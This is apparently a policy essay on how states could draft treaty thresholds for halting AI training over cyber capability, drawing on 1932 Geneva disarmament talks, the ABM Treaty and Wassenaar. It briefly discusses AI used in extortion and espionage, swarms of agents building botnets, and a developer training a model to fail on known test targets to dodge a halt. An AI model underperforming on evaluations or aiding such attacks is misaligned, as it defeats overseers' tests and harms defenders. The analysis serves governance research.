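On June 22, the heads of the cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". If they are right, a defense-relative threshold can't rely on a year-old assessment of defenses.

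The agencies told organizations to connect fewer systems to the internet, install patches faster, replace unsupported software, restrict access and rehearse for a break-in. They acknowledged that none of this was new, but argued that organizations now have less time to do what they should have done already. CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* took the agencies' statement to mean that AI would soon overcome current security know-how, which is a stronger claim than their advice supports. As CyberScoop noted, the statement doesn't cite specific secret sources for its timeline, so readers have to judge the timeline largely on public evidence.

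In September, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) collected several security experts' objections to the most frightening claims about AI. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne thinks talk of AI hacking everything and then killing everyone is poorly reasoned. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, argues that companies can monitor their agents, limit what they may do and look for unusual behavior, though this sacrifices some speed and capability.

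Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of taking over the internet. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected that Amodei hadn't explained how the botnet would break in, survive or avoid the police. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, added that the most capable models run only on specialized machines in data centers, so they couldn't copy themselves onto ordinary computers and keep running.

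These are good objections to claims about a takeover of the internet, but the Five Eyes agencies made no such claim. Tait's point is also little reassurance for a hospital, because an attacker can use a model over the internet while the model stays in its developer's data center. The experts and the agencies disagree less than the headlines suggest, since both recommend established controls and neither claims that most organizations have put them in place.

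Firefox provides evidence for both. Some years ago, outside researchers escaped the browser's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their properties. Mozilla then changed the design so that the privileged part of the browser froze its prototypes by default. When Mozilla later read the AI models' logs, it found that the models had tried this route many times and failed. That one change had blocked a whole family of attacks, including attempts by models that didn't exist when Mozilla made it.

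An assessment of Firefox's security could go out of date within months. In April, Mozilla's technology chief, Bobby Holley, said that the browser's defects were finite and that defenders could finally find them all, though Mozilla added that it hadn't found them all yet. By November, GPT-6 Cyber had found dozens more high-severity flaws, so anyone who had taken the April cleanup as proof that few serious flaws remained would have been wrong.

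Whether established controls "still work" therefore depends on whether organizations use them. Multi-factor authentication is some of the oldest advice in the field, yet Verizon found that only 23% of the outside suppliers it examined had fully corrected missing or badly secured multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. An evaluator who tested a model against a network with every recommended control in place would be testing it against a defense that few of these suppliers had.

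### The slowest step

For software with a well-staffed team, installing fixes is the slowest of the four steps. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in a month, but the median organization needed 43 days to install fixes everywhere, even for flaws in CISA's catalog, which lists only those that attackers have used. For volunteer-run projects, writing the fix probably takes even longer. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by May had no known patch in November. The two delays aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic's reports include many minor flaws.

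Slow repair makes a defense-relative threshold easier to cross than the argument about equal access to AI implies. Anthropic's figure of two weeks to write a fix and Verizon's figure of 43 days to install it add up to 57 days, almost twice the patch time in the earlier race model. With 57 days and the same invented discovery rates, the attacker wins 38% of races before AI and 89% once both sides find flaws ten times faster. A rule that halted training when attackers won more than half of races would take effect once both sides found flaws about twice as fast as before AI. Several Glasswing partners already report a tenfold gain, though they had Mythos Preview and most attackers presumably didn't.

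Many tests leave out this delay. Meta's first framework measured models against a fully patched network, which in effect sets installation time to zero. A model that could exploit only recently published flaws would fail against that network but still get into many real ones. A more realistic test would copy the delays that surveys find, such as by leaving a flaw open on 35% of machines four weeks after CISA lists it. The threshold would then change if operators started installing fixes faster.

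The survey data is also out of date by the time it is used. Verizon publishes once a year, and its 2026 report covers the period up to November 2025. If an agreement had used those patch times to judge GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026, it would have compared the newest model with defenders from before Mythos Preview. Some of those defenders may since have become faster, and others may have become overloaded.

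## Earlier agreements that defined weapons by the defenses they defeat

A defense-relative agreement would require governments to accept one definition of "what defenders can withstand". They faced similar problems when drafting agreements on guns, missile interceptors and spyware.

### Geneva, 1932

In April 1932, the League of Nations disarmament conference in Geneva passed two resolutions on qualitative disarmament, which meant banning certain types of weapon, or putting them under international control, instead of limiting how many each country could have. Hansard (1932) has the British government's account of both. The conference adopted the principle on a British proposal, and separate commissions on naval, land and air weapons had to identify the weapons that were most specifically offensive, "most efficacious against national defence" or most threatening to civilians. The second criterion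 is defense-relative, but it doesn't specify which nation's defense or at what date.

The Naval Commission found that nearly every naval weapon could serve both attack and defense, and that the balance between the two varied with each country's circumstances. It failed to agree on a single text, so it listed the delegations' separate opinions. The League of Nations' *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1932), a volume of conference documents, contains all these opinions. The table shows whether six delegations considered each type of ship specifically offensive or especially effective against national defense.

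| Delegation | Capital ships (battleships) | Aircraft carriers | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | Depends on the aircraft aboard | No |
| Japan | No | Yes | No |
| France | Above a certain size | No | No |
| Italy | Yes | Yes | Only if there were no capital ships |
| Germany | Above 10,000 tons, with guns over 11 inches | Yes | Yes |

Most of these answers suited the country that gave them. The United States, Britain and Japan had the largest battle fleets, and they described capital ships as the backbone of defense for countries that depend on the sea. Germany based its answers on the Treaty of Versailles, which already denied it large battleships and submarines, so a general ban would have taken nothing from it and put its neighbors under the same limits. Japan called the submarine indispensable to a country with an inferior navy and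 wanted to keep boats of at least 2,000 tons. Self-interest doesn't explain every answer, though. Japan classed aircraft carriers as offensive even though it had them, perhaps because it worried more about American ones.

Some answers also depended on other weapons. Italy and China argued that submarines were defensive as long as other navies had capital ships, but would become offensive if those ships disappeared. France set its limit for capital ships at the tonnage needed for adequate protection against "present-day methods of attack", a figure that would have risen as torpedoes and bombs improved.

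### Guns, tanks and concrete

The Land Commission made more progress because its experts could assess guns against specific fortifications. They agreed that destroying a fort with about two meters of concrete took a gun of more than 320 mm caliber (the width of the barrel), firing shells of more than 500 kg. For a fort with about one meter of concrete, they gave a caliber of about 250 mm and a shell of about 200 kg. The commission unanimously adopted a text that called mobile guns of these sizes the most threatening to national defense.

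The delegations disagreed about guns smaller than 250 mm. One group thought guns became threatening at about 100 mm, another at 155 mm and a third at 220 mm, while others considered all these guns more necessary to defense than threatening to it. They disagreed because the threat from a gun depended on the defenses it faced. By the experts' figures, a 155 mm shell penetrated only 45 cm of concrete, so it could do little to a strong fort, but guns of that size could wreck most trenches and other hastily built defenses. A 155 mm gun could therefore reasonably seem harmless to a country protected by modern forts but not to a neighbor that had only trenches.

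The commission acknowledged in its text that the lowest offensive caliber was "a relative one". Some delegations thought it should be lower where the defender was weaker. Taken literally, that would have required a different limit for each pair of neighbors, and a new one whenever one of them built a fort. Other delegations said the limit also depended on the defender's artillery, the strength of the target and the strategic situation. The Soviet delegation objected to any mention of relativity and dismissed the report as an "interminable series of technical arguments". It wanted a fixed limit of about 100 mm and a ban on all armored vehicles.

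Tanks raised the same dispute over which defender to measure a weapon against. The experts thought that no tank could assault a modern fort of even average strength, and that ditches, mines and concrete blocks could make a line of forts almost invulnerable to tanks. France concluded that only tanks of about 70 tons or more, heavy enough to survive a fort's guns, should count as offensive. Britain drew the line at 25 tons, based on what tanks could do on an ordinary battlefield. Austria, Hungary, Italy and the Netherlands pointed out that a complete system of obstacles was very expensive and often impossible to build across farmland. Hospitals that can't patch their software quickly are in a similar position to countries that couldn't build those obstacles.

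Germany argued in the Air Commission that every military aircraft was offensive against a country with no defense against aircraft. The commission rejected this by 22 votes to 7. Italy applied a relative standard even to border forts. It held that a fort was defensive if the neighboring country had forts of similar strength, but gradually became offensive if the neighbor's forts were much weaker or didn't exist.

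Gibson, the acting head of the American delegation, blamed politics. In a telegram to Washington at the end of May, he passed on the view of an American officer on the expert committee that each country's political worries had prevented agreement on how to tell a tank from an armored car. The defeated powers wanted to abolish everything the peace treaties denied them, France disliked any restriction on mechanized warfare, and Britain wanted to protect its lighter vehicles. This explanation is convincing but incomplete, and it comes from a delegation that had itself classed American battleships and carriers as defensive. The experts' findings about guns suggest that impartial officers would also have disagreed, because the answer depended on the defender. Each government could therefore choose the defender that suited it and justify the choice on technical grounds.

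The commissions never agreed on a list of the weapons most effective against national defense. According to *Disarmament*, a July newspaper comment in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, the Land Commission had at one stage reported no agreement on the offensive qualities of any land weapon. The writer thought politicians had rescued something in the final weeks, but the conference eventually ended without a disarmament treaty.

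A committee on chemical and biological weapons did better by leaving open whether gas was especially effective against national defense. According to the League of Nations' *Report to the General Commission* (1932), its members disagreed about this and decided they didn't need to settle it. They agreed unanimously that chemical weapons threatened civilians, because nobody can control gas after releasing it.

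The committee then defined chemical weapons by their harmful effects on people and animals, so that the definition would cover substances not yet discovered. It refused to rank gases by how harmful they were, partly because the ranking would have needed constant updating. A better gas mask would not have changed which substances the definition covered. Later agreements have combined a general standard of this kind with a list of named items.

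### The ABM Treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty did the reverse, restricting defensive weapons according to the attacks they could stop. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prevent each other from building a nationwide shield against long-range nuclear missiles, because a country with such a shield might think it could strike first and survive the response. The treaty therefore limited ABM systems and barred both countries from giving any other system the capability "to counter strategic ballistic missiles".

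For about two decades, the wording caused few problems that the parties couldn't handle. According to a treaty history hosted by Fredsakademiet, a Danish peace organization, the first formal review, in 1977, concluded that the treaty had operated effectively and needed no amendment. Theater missile defense, which is meant to protect troops and allies from shorter-range missiles, caused more trouble because a system good enough to stop those missiles might also stop some strategic ones. Russia feared that the United States would use such systems against its nuclear deterrent. After another review in October 1993, the parties' standing commission held many sessions on how to distinguish theater defenses from strategic ones.

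Theater missile defense was hard to separate from strategic missile defense because stopping a missile depends on speed and warning time, which vary continuously. Suppose a radar first sees a warhead 700 km away. A warhead from a missile with a 3,500 km range travels at about 5 km/s and arrives in 140 seconds. One from an intercontinental missile travels at about 7 km/s and arrives in 100 seconds. Ignoring the time needed to accelerate, an interceptor flying at 3 km/s can cover 420 km before the slower warhead arrives and 300 km before the faster one does. The interceptor is less useful against the faster warhead, but its capability doesn't change sharply at any point that could serve as the boundary between the two kinds of defense.

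In March 1997, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin declared in the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Russia-United States Joint Statement Concerning the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (1997) that they wanted to preserve the treaty while allowing effective theater defenses. Two agreed statements followed on September 26. The first, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1997), covered slower interceptors. A system would count as lacking the forbidden capability if, in tests:

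- its interceptor never exceeded 3 km/s;
- the target missile never exceeded 5 km/s;
- the target missile's range did not exceed 3,500 km.

This settled the status of a whole class of weapons, so neither government had to estimate whether a slow interceptor might hit a strategic missile. Each could check the other's tests against fixed numbers. For the second statement, a document reproduced by NTI (1997), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, specified that the parties would measure speeds relative to the rotating Earth. The choice mattered because the ground at the equator moves at almost half a kilometer per second, so an interceptor flying east there at 2.7 km/s relative to the ground would be traveling at nearly 3.2 km/s if the Earth's rotation were added.

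The second statement left the legality of faster interceptors partly open. It limited their tests to the same targets and banned space-based interceptors to avoid "ambiguous situations" (text also reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists). But passing those tests didn't make a faster system legal, and each government still had to decide for itself whether such a system complied with the original, relative wording. The presidents had tried to calm worries about such systems by declaring that neither country planned to test the faster interceptors against ballistic targets before April 1999, or to build land-based ones that exceeded 5.5 km/s (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). These declarations were much weaker than limits because either country could change its plans.

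The numbers also measured only what a government tested, so its weapon could be more capable than they showed. Earlier warning from satellites, for example, could give a slow interceptor more time to reach a strategic warhead, and the interceptor would still have counted as compliant. The parties accepted some inaccuracy to get a rule that both could apply in the same way.

The statements never took effect because the United States never ratified them, and it withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002. So nobody knows whether the 3 km/s line would have remained effective once engineers had a reason to design interceptors just below it.

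### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of conventional weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software". Software fits the definition only if it is specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's "protective countermeasures". It must also extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

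The Wassenaar Arrangement's members wanted to control commercial spyware. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, gives the example of FinFisher, which its maker marketed to secret police agencies. The members tried to keep the control narrow by applying it to supporting products. According to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, an exporter needed a license for software that creates, delivers and commands intrusion software, but not for the program that infects the victim's device. The Arrangement's *Changes made to the lists 2012-2016* shows that the control also covered "technology", which can include technical knowledge, for developing intrusion software.

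This definition refers to defenses but doesn't specify how strong they must be. A program designed to defeat a ten-year-old protection meets it, just as one that escapes the latest browser sandbox does. The older program still meets it however much defenders improve their systems. The definition therefore stays stable as defenses change, unlike the tests used in Geneva, but it covers a great deal of software.

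Security researchers objected that the rule covered their own work. They write exploits to prove that flaws are real and build tools to attack clients' networks with permission. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, *Pardon the Intrusion* (2015), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, noted that the definition excluded debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and some other common products. Critics still thought the definition was far too broad. An opinion article in The Hill argued that the original wording would have required licenses for nearly anyone whose defensive security work crossed a border.

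A control that refers to defenses could have weakened them by delaying patches. For example, a researcher who explained to foreign maintainers exactly how to exploit a flaw like the one Irregular found in the database system might have been exporting controlled technology. If the license took a month, the rule would have added a month to the time it took to patch the flaw.

The United States paused its rule after the protests, while the other members went ahead. In December 2017 the members amended the text to exempt certain purposes, but kept the reference to protective countermeasures. Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, welcomed the coverage of digital weapons in principle and described how the changes protected the reporting of flaws and the shutdown of botnets. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned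 Over Wassenaar Arrangement* argued that, despite changes to the text, the wording didn't adequately separate beneficial from malicious software.

The definition survives partly because countries don't have to apply it the same way. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* explains that the arrangement can't legally bind its members, who apply the controls through their own export laws. If a company wants to sell the same attack-testing product to a foreign bank and to a foreign secret police force, a licensing official can approve the first sale and refuse the second, because the official considers the customer as well as the software. The arrangement survives even if another country's official would have decided differently, but exporters face delays and can't always predict the decision.

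### Comparison with a training halt

The consequences of meeting a definition seem to have mattered more than how precise it was. Wassenaar's wording is at least as vague as the Geneva resolution's, but an exporter whose product meets it usually has to apply for a license. In Geneva, a government that agreed its battleships were offensive could have lost them. A training halt is closer to the Geneva case, since it would stop a country's developers from building their next models. Export officials can manage vague relative wording, but it would probably fail in disputes over a halt.

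Negotiations over AI thresholds would probably divide strong and weak defenders in the same way. A government with leading AI developers would have reason to measure models against the best-defended networks, as France measured tanks against forts. A government with poorly protected hospitals and no leading developer would have reason to choose a weaker defender, as Germany did with aircraft. The comparison isn't exact, because governments in 1932 knew which ships they stood to lose, while nobody knows exactly which future model will cross a threshold. That uncertainty could make agreement easier, but it helps only a little if everyone can already see which companies are ahead.

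The 1997 statements are the most useful of the three precedents for drafting, but their method depended on how missiles are tested. An army is unlikely to rely on an interceptor it has never fired at a realistic target, so limiting tests also limits usable capability, and other countries can often observe missile tests from outside. An AI model, however, can have a dangerous ability that nobody has tested, and limiting tests would only make that ability harder to discover. A rival government also can't watch a model attack a simulated network inside a developer's data center unless the developer lets it in. States could copy the use of fixed numbers, but they would need inspectors or shared test equipment to check that the limits are being followed.

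The numbers also did not settle the status of the most capable interceptors, which each government judged for itself. A halt agreement with the same gap would settle the status of weaker models but not of the most capable ones, which are the reason to have a halt threshold.

Of the earlier agreements, Wassenaar is the closest in subject matter to a cyber halt, but its definition would make a poor threshold. A model would meet it if it could write even one program designed to defeat a protective countermeasure, whether or not the program worked against current defenses. GPT-5.5's single full success on ExploitBench would probably have been enough, months before OpenAI rated Astra Critical. A halt based on this definition would have stopped training at a much lower level of capability than most developers' frameworks provide for.

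National discretion would also affect a halt threshold differently from spyware licensing. A country that refuses to license a spyware tool loses a sale if another country licenses it. But a country that stops training a model falls behind in AI if another decides that its own best model, though similar, is below the threshold. The stricter country may then have to defend itself against whatever the other builds, and it would have a strong reason to read the threshold more loosely at the next test.

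## Drafting a cyber trigger that states could sign

The disputes over guns and missile interceptors were often about a single phrase, so the two kinds of halt threshold are easiest to compare as treaty clauses. Both clauses below are illustrations with invented numbers.

An absolute clause might read:

> A party shall halt further training of any AI model that takes control of at least 25 of the 50 systems in the sealed annex. The Test Center shall run each system with the settings and patches of January 1, 2027. A model takes control of a system if it succeeds in five of ten attempts of up to 2,000 turns each. Training may resume when the Test Center finds that the safeguards in Annex B are in place.

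A defense-relative clause might read:

> A party shall halt training of any AI model if the Review Panel finds that attackers using it would, within 12 months, interrupt essential services for more than 24 hours at over 1% of the hospitals, water suppliers and power suppliers in any party's territory. The Panel shall assume that these operators have the defenses in use on the date of the test and the best AI model then on general sale. Training may resume when the Panel finds that that share has fallen to 1% or less.

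### Terms of the absolute clause

The phrase "any AI model" leaves a gap, because a developer whose model is halted could start another with the same data and methods, and the new model would count as below the threshold until someone tested it. Drafters could close this gap by also halting any later run that uses at least as much computation as the halted model. The phrase "further training" is too broad, because it includes training that teaches a model to refuse attackers' requests. An exemption for safety training would be sensible, but drafters would have to define it tightly to keep developers from labeling other work as safety training.

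"Takes control" means something different for each system. For a browser, it might mean running the attacker's code on the user's machine, and for a company network, it might mean getting into an administrator's account. The annex therefore needs 50 separate definitions of success, but experts can write them before any model is tested.

Choosing the targets is harder, because the country with the better models would want difficult ones and its rival would want easy ones. Each country could nominate 40 targets and let the other strike out 15, leaving 25 from each. Both would probably stick to commercial software, since a government that nominated the control software of its own power stations would have to give its rival a copy.

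Both governments would then know the whole list, and either could leak it to its developers. Even half the list would be enough to defeat the test. If a developer trained its model to fail on 25 known targets, the model could trigger a halt only by breaking all the other 25. It would be safer for the governments to approve several hundred products and for the Test Center to draw 50 by lot. A model that failed on hundreds of common products would probably also be worse at the defensive work its developer wants to sell. With a random draw, however, a model near the threshold could pass or fail by luck.

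If the list is secret, companies can't tell whether their next model will trigger a halt. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests a compromise modeled on US export controls, under which the government published thresholds such as encryption key length but kept its assessment methods classified. The analogy is imperfect because a company can measure its own key's length but can't score its model against targets it has never seen. The Test Center could publish a practice set of similar difficulty so that developers could estimate their models' scores.

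The test could also give the Test Center's staff working attacks on software used in both countries, because a model that breaks 25 important systems may do it with zero-days that still exist in the current versions. Staff on loan from a rival's intelligence service could take those attacks home. The agreement would need to require the Test Center to report each flaw to the software's maintainers at once, before it reported the score to either government.

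After maintainers patch the listed flaws, the clause can still halt training over attacks that no longer work on updated systems. The drafters can limit this by giving the list an expiry date, but they then have to decide what happens if the parties can't agree on a new one. If the old list lapses, a country that wants to keep training can refuse to agree to a new list. If it stays in force, a country that benefits from the halt can do the same, however obsolete the old list becomes.

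### Terms of the relative clause

The relative clause needs no list of targets and doesn't go out of date in the same way. It uses the net-harm meaning of what defenders can withstand, and its drafters would have to settle six things:

- Whose defenders count. The illustration covers hospitals and suppliers of water and power, but not banks, ports or the cloud companies that many hospitals rely on.
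- Which AI model they hold. "On general sale" assumes that a hospital uses whatever it could buy. In June, President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools, including some of the most capable models. But an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, warns that people who can direct such models are scarce in the sectors most at risk.
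- What they are protecting. The illustration counts interrupted services, so a spy who copied every patient record without stopping any treatment would not count.
- What rate of loss is too high. Criminals already shut down some hospitals without advanced AI, so the drafters must decide whether 1% is the total or the increase that the model causes.
- Over what period. A steady loss of 0.2% a month comes to about 2.4% a year. It would exceed a limit of 1% a year but not one of 1% a month.
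- On whose word. The illustration leaves the finding to a Review Panel, without specifying its members, its voting rule or the evidence it must have.

As in the earlier net-harm example, the loss also depends on how often attackers try. If simulated attacks succeed against 4% of operators, one serious attempt a year for every five operators gives an expected loss of 0.8%, which is below the limit, but twice as many attempts give 1.6%. The panel would therefore have to forecast how often criminals and foreign governments will attack, and the forecasts of two honest panels could easily differ by a factor of two.

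### Reasons to misstate defenses

A government with leading developers would gain from claiming that its defenses are strong. If the panel used something like the earlier race model, with both sides searching ten times faster, a government whose operators took 57 days to patch could avoid a halt by falsely reporting 12 days. Under the "any party" wording, a government with no leading developers can stop its rivals' training by reporting that its own hospitals are worse protected than they are.

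The panel could ask for proof, but good proof would help an attacker. Patch records showing which 40 of a country's 1,000 hospitals run an unpatched product would give an attacker 40 targets. A national average reveals much less, but a rival has little reason to believe an average that it can't trace back to particular hospitals. A government can't safely stay silent either, because rivals may reason that a country with strong defenses would have proved it. They couldn't tell whether the government was hiding weak defenses or only protecting its hospitals.

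Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that US tests of AI models could give the government early knowledge of new offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. A Review Panel would need much of the same knowledge from every party.

Countries with unequal defenses would also reach the threshold at different times. Suppose country A has 9,000 operators and country B has 1,000. A first generation of AI models would cause losses of 0.2% a year in A and 0.8% in B, and each new generation doubles both figures. The wording then determines when each country has to stop:

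| Operators that count | Country A halts at | Country B halts at |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's own | Fourth generation | Second generation |
| Any party's | Second generation | Second generation |
| All parties' combined | Third generation | Third generation |

If each country counts only its own operators, B has to stop two generations before A, even though A's models can attack B's hospitals, so B would be foolish to sign. If any party's operators count, A's developers have to stop because of hospitals that A doesn't control, so A would probably insist that B improve its defenses before the agreement took effect. A compromise that combines all the operators gives B's hospitals little weight. By the time the combined losses exceed 1%, B is losing 3.2% of its operators a year.

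Secret stockpiles of software flaws make the danger even harder to measure. A government with 20 unused zero-days could give them to a model, which would then only have to carry out the attacks. A panel that tested the model without them would underestimate what that government could do. The stockpile could also last for years. At the rate of rediscovery in the RAND study, about 19 of the 20 would still be unknown to others a year later. No government is likely to declare its stockpile, because each flaw becomes useless once others know about it. An absolute clause avoids most of this problem because it measures what the model can do on its own against the listed systems.

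Governments could also use a defense-relative clause to argue against ever halting. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If better AI is part of a country's defense, a halt will reduce its defenders' ability to withstand attacks unless rivals halt too. A government could make this argument sincerely, and the panel would have difficulty refuting it.

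### An open standard and someone to apply it

A supporter of the relative clause could reply that law often works with open standards. Courts can hold drivers to "reasonable care" without a list of every careless act because a judge has the power to decide what the phrase means in each case. On this view, states need a trusted body to apply "what defenders can withstand" more than they need an exact definition of it.

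The reply works well inside one country. Trump's order doesn't define a threshold for advanced cyber capability, but it gives the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the authority to set one after consulting other officials. But another country has no reason to accept the NSA's decision, since the NSA also gathers intelligence on foreign governments.

Rival countries have sometimes accepted an international judge. For more than two decades, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body decided imprecise questions, such as whether a trade restriction was "necessary" to protect human health. In 2014 it ruled against China's limits on exports of rare earths, and China lifted them the following year. But the United States objected to how the body handled other cases and blocked the appointment of new members. Since December 2019, the body has had too few members to hear appeals.

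A country that loses a trade case can change its tariffs and keep trading, but lost time in AI may be much harder to recover. The Cipher Brief reports that Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said China was months or even weeks from matching American frontier AI. If he is right, a mistaken three-month halt could erase the entire US lead.

The voting rule wouldn't remove this fear. Suppose the Review Panel has two American members, two Chinese members and one from a neutral country. If a majority decides, the neutral member will settle every case that splits the American and Chinese members, and both governments will fight over who gets that seat. If the panel has to be unanimous, either government can prevent a finding against its own developers.

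Current politics make such a body even less likely. Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi Jinping has called for more international cooperation, but that is a much weaker commitment than letting foreign officials stop a Chinese training run.

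A Test Center would face some of the same objections, but it would have less discretion than a Review Panel. Its staff would follow a procedure that both governments had approved in advance, so each government could predict roughly what it was agreeing to. This seems to make the absolute clause much easier to sign, even though its targets become obsolete.

### What governments and proposals have written so far

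Governments have known for some time that they need common thresholds. Jackson and colleagues write that one goal of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul was to define the point at which risks become severe. In January 2026, they found that nobody had published a set of thresholds that everyone accepted.

The attempt with the closest links to both China and the West came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Their meeting in Beijing produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A red line is a limit that no one should cross. The following year, a campaign launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. The Future Society, a nonprofit which helped organize the campaign, continued the work at a meeting of experts in London and reported on that meeting in *Defining and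 Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026).

| Document | What it contains on cyber | Kind of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Unclear, but closer to relative, since losses depend on defenses |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | No cyber threshold in the main text | None |
| The Future Society | A warning that AI could find and exploit zero-days faster than defenders can cope | Relative as a description, but not a threshold |
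| Executive Order 14409 | A secret benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities | Unclear |

The IDAIS wording has no baseline, so it would not settle a dispute over whether AI systems had crossed the red line. Jackson and colleagues describe two incidents that could cause such a dispute. In early 2025, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in a month, with ransom demands of up to \$500,000. Later that year, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. One government could argue that these incidents showed AI systems crossing the red line. Another could answer that people still directed the attacks, that demands are not losses, and that spying is not financial harm.

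IDAIS usefully places the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems won't cross a red line. Doubt would therefore count against further training. IDAIS also proposes an international audit of whether each country's regulations meet global standards, with countries that fail losing access to global markets. This is milder than having a panel judge each model, and governments might accept it more readily because the auditors would examine laws instead of secret network defenses.

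The Global Call asks for "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* reports that the Call's accompanying questions and answers give a cyber example, a ban on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can attack computer systems and disrupt critical infrastructure. Because the ban restricts release, a developer could still train such an agent and keep it private. The ban is also implicitly relative to defenses, since they affect whether an agent can disrupt infrastructure. IPU, the international organization of national parliaments, describes the Call as seeking "categorical prohibitions", which suggests that the Call's supporters don't want limits that rise as defenses improve.

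A ban on a particular use of AI is easier to write than a halt threshold. As the World Economic Forum (2025) explains, governments would usually enforce limits on use by penalizing violations afterward. A halt has to come before the harm, so it depends on a finding about what a model could do.

At the London meeting, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks. The Future Society reports that they worried about AI outpacing defenders, but the cyber red lines they considered were a ban on models that can communicate in hidden codes and limits on AI access to sensitive data. Some participants suggested capability thresholds that could stop development, but they proposed these for the risk of losing control of AI and didn't define the levels. They also expected governments to claim exemptions on national security grounds.

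Published draft treaties tend to avoid the problem by regulating computation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft agreement in 2025 that would limit the scale of training runs. This limit is absolute because it doesn't depend on anyone's network defenses, but it restricts computation rather than cyber capability. If developers found more efficient ways to train, they could still build models that are better at hacking while staying within the limit.

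Chinese organizations have also worked on limits. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organization, published a risk framework that covers cyberattacks and separates "yellow lines" for early warning from "red lines" for intolerable risk. That structure could work with either kind of baseline. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, a Chinese standards body published a draft list of planned standards in January 2025 that included the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. A standard could eventually supply the test procedures that an absolute clause needs, but the plan doesn't yet set a level.

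Trump's order is the only one of these government acts that creates a specific cyber threshold. A model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing under this scheme and doesn't mention halting training. It refers to the capabilities of models and doesn't specify a defender, which suggests an absolute threshold, but the secret benchmark could use current networks as its targets, which would make the threshold depend on current defenses.

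The threshold was due by August 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finished the framework but kept it confidential. OpenAI had submitted Astra for review, but neither the government nor the company has to publish the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to relying on faith in institutions instead of verifiable evidence when accepting AI's most consequential outputs. Foreign governments have even less reason to trust a secret American test, so the United States would have to reveal at least part of its method before it could propose the same threshold to China.

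The order's mild wording also understates what the US government can do without a published threshold. De Mooy notes that in the eight weeks after Trump signed the order, a separate export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. A government that already has this power may see little advantage in binding itself to a definition.

### The US-China dialogue since October

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese text uses "AI".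 The difference does little harm in an announcement, but a halt agreement would need one definition of the models it covered.

On November 10, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange is the most promising part of the dialogue for a cyber threshold. If both governments ran the same tests in the same way, they would have the start of an absolute clause, even if they hadn't agreed on a score that would stop training.

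Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, an interviewer asked Trump what these would involve, and he said they hadn't gone into definitions. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

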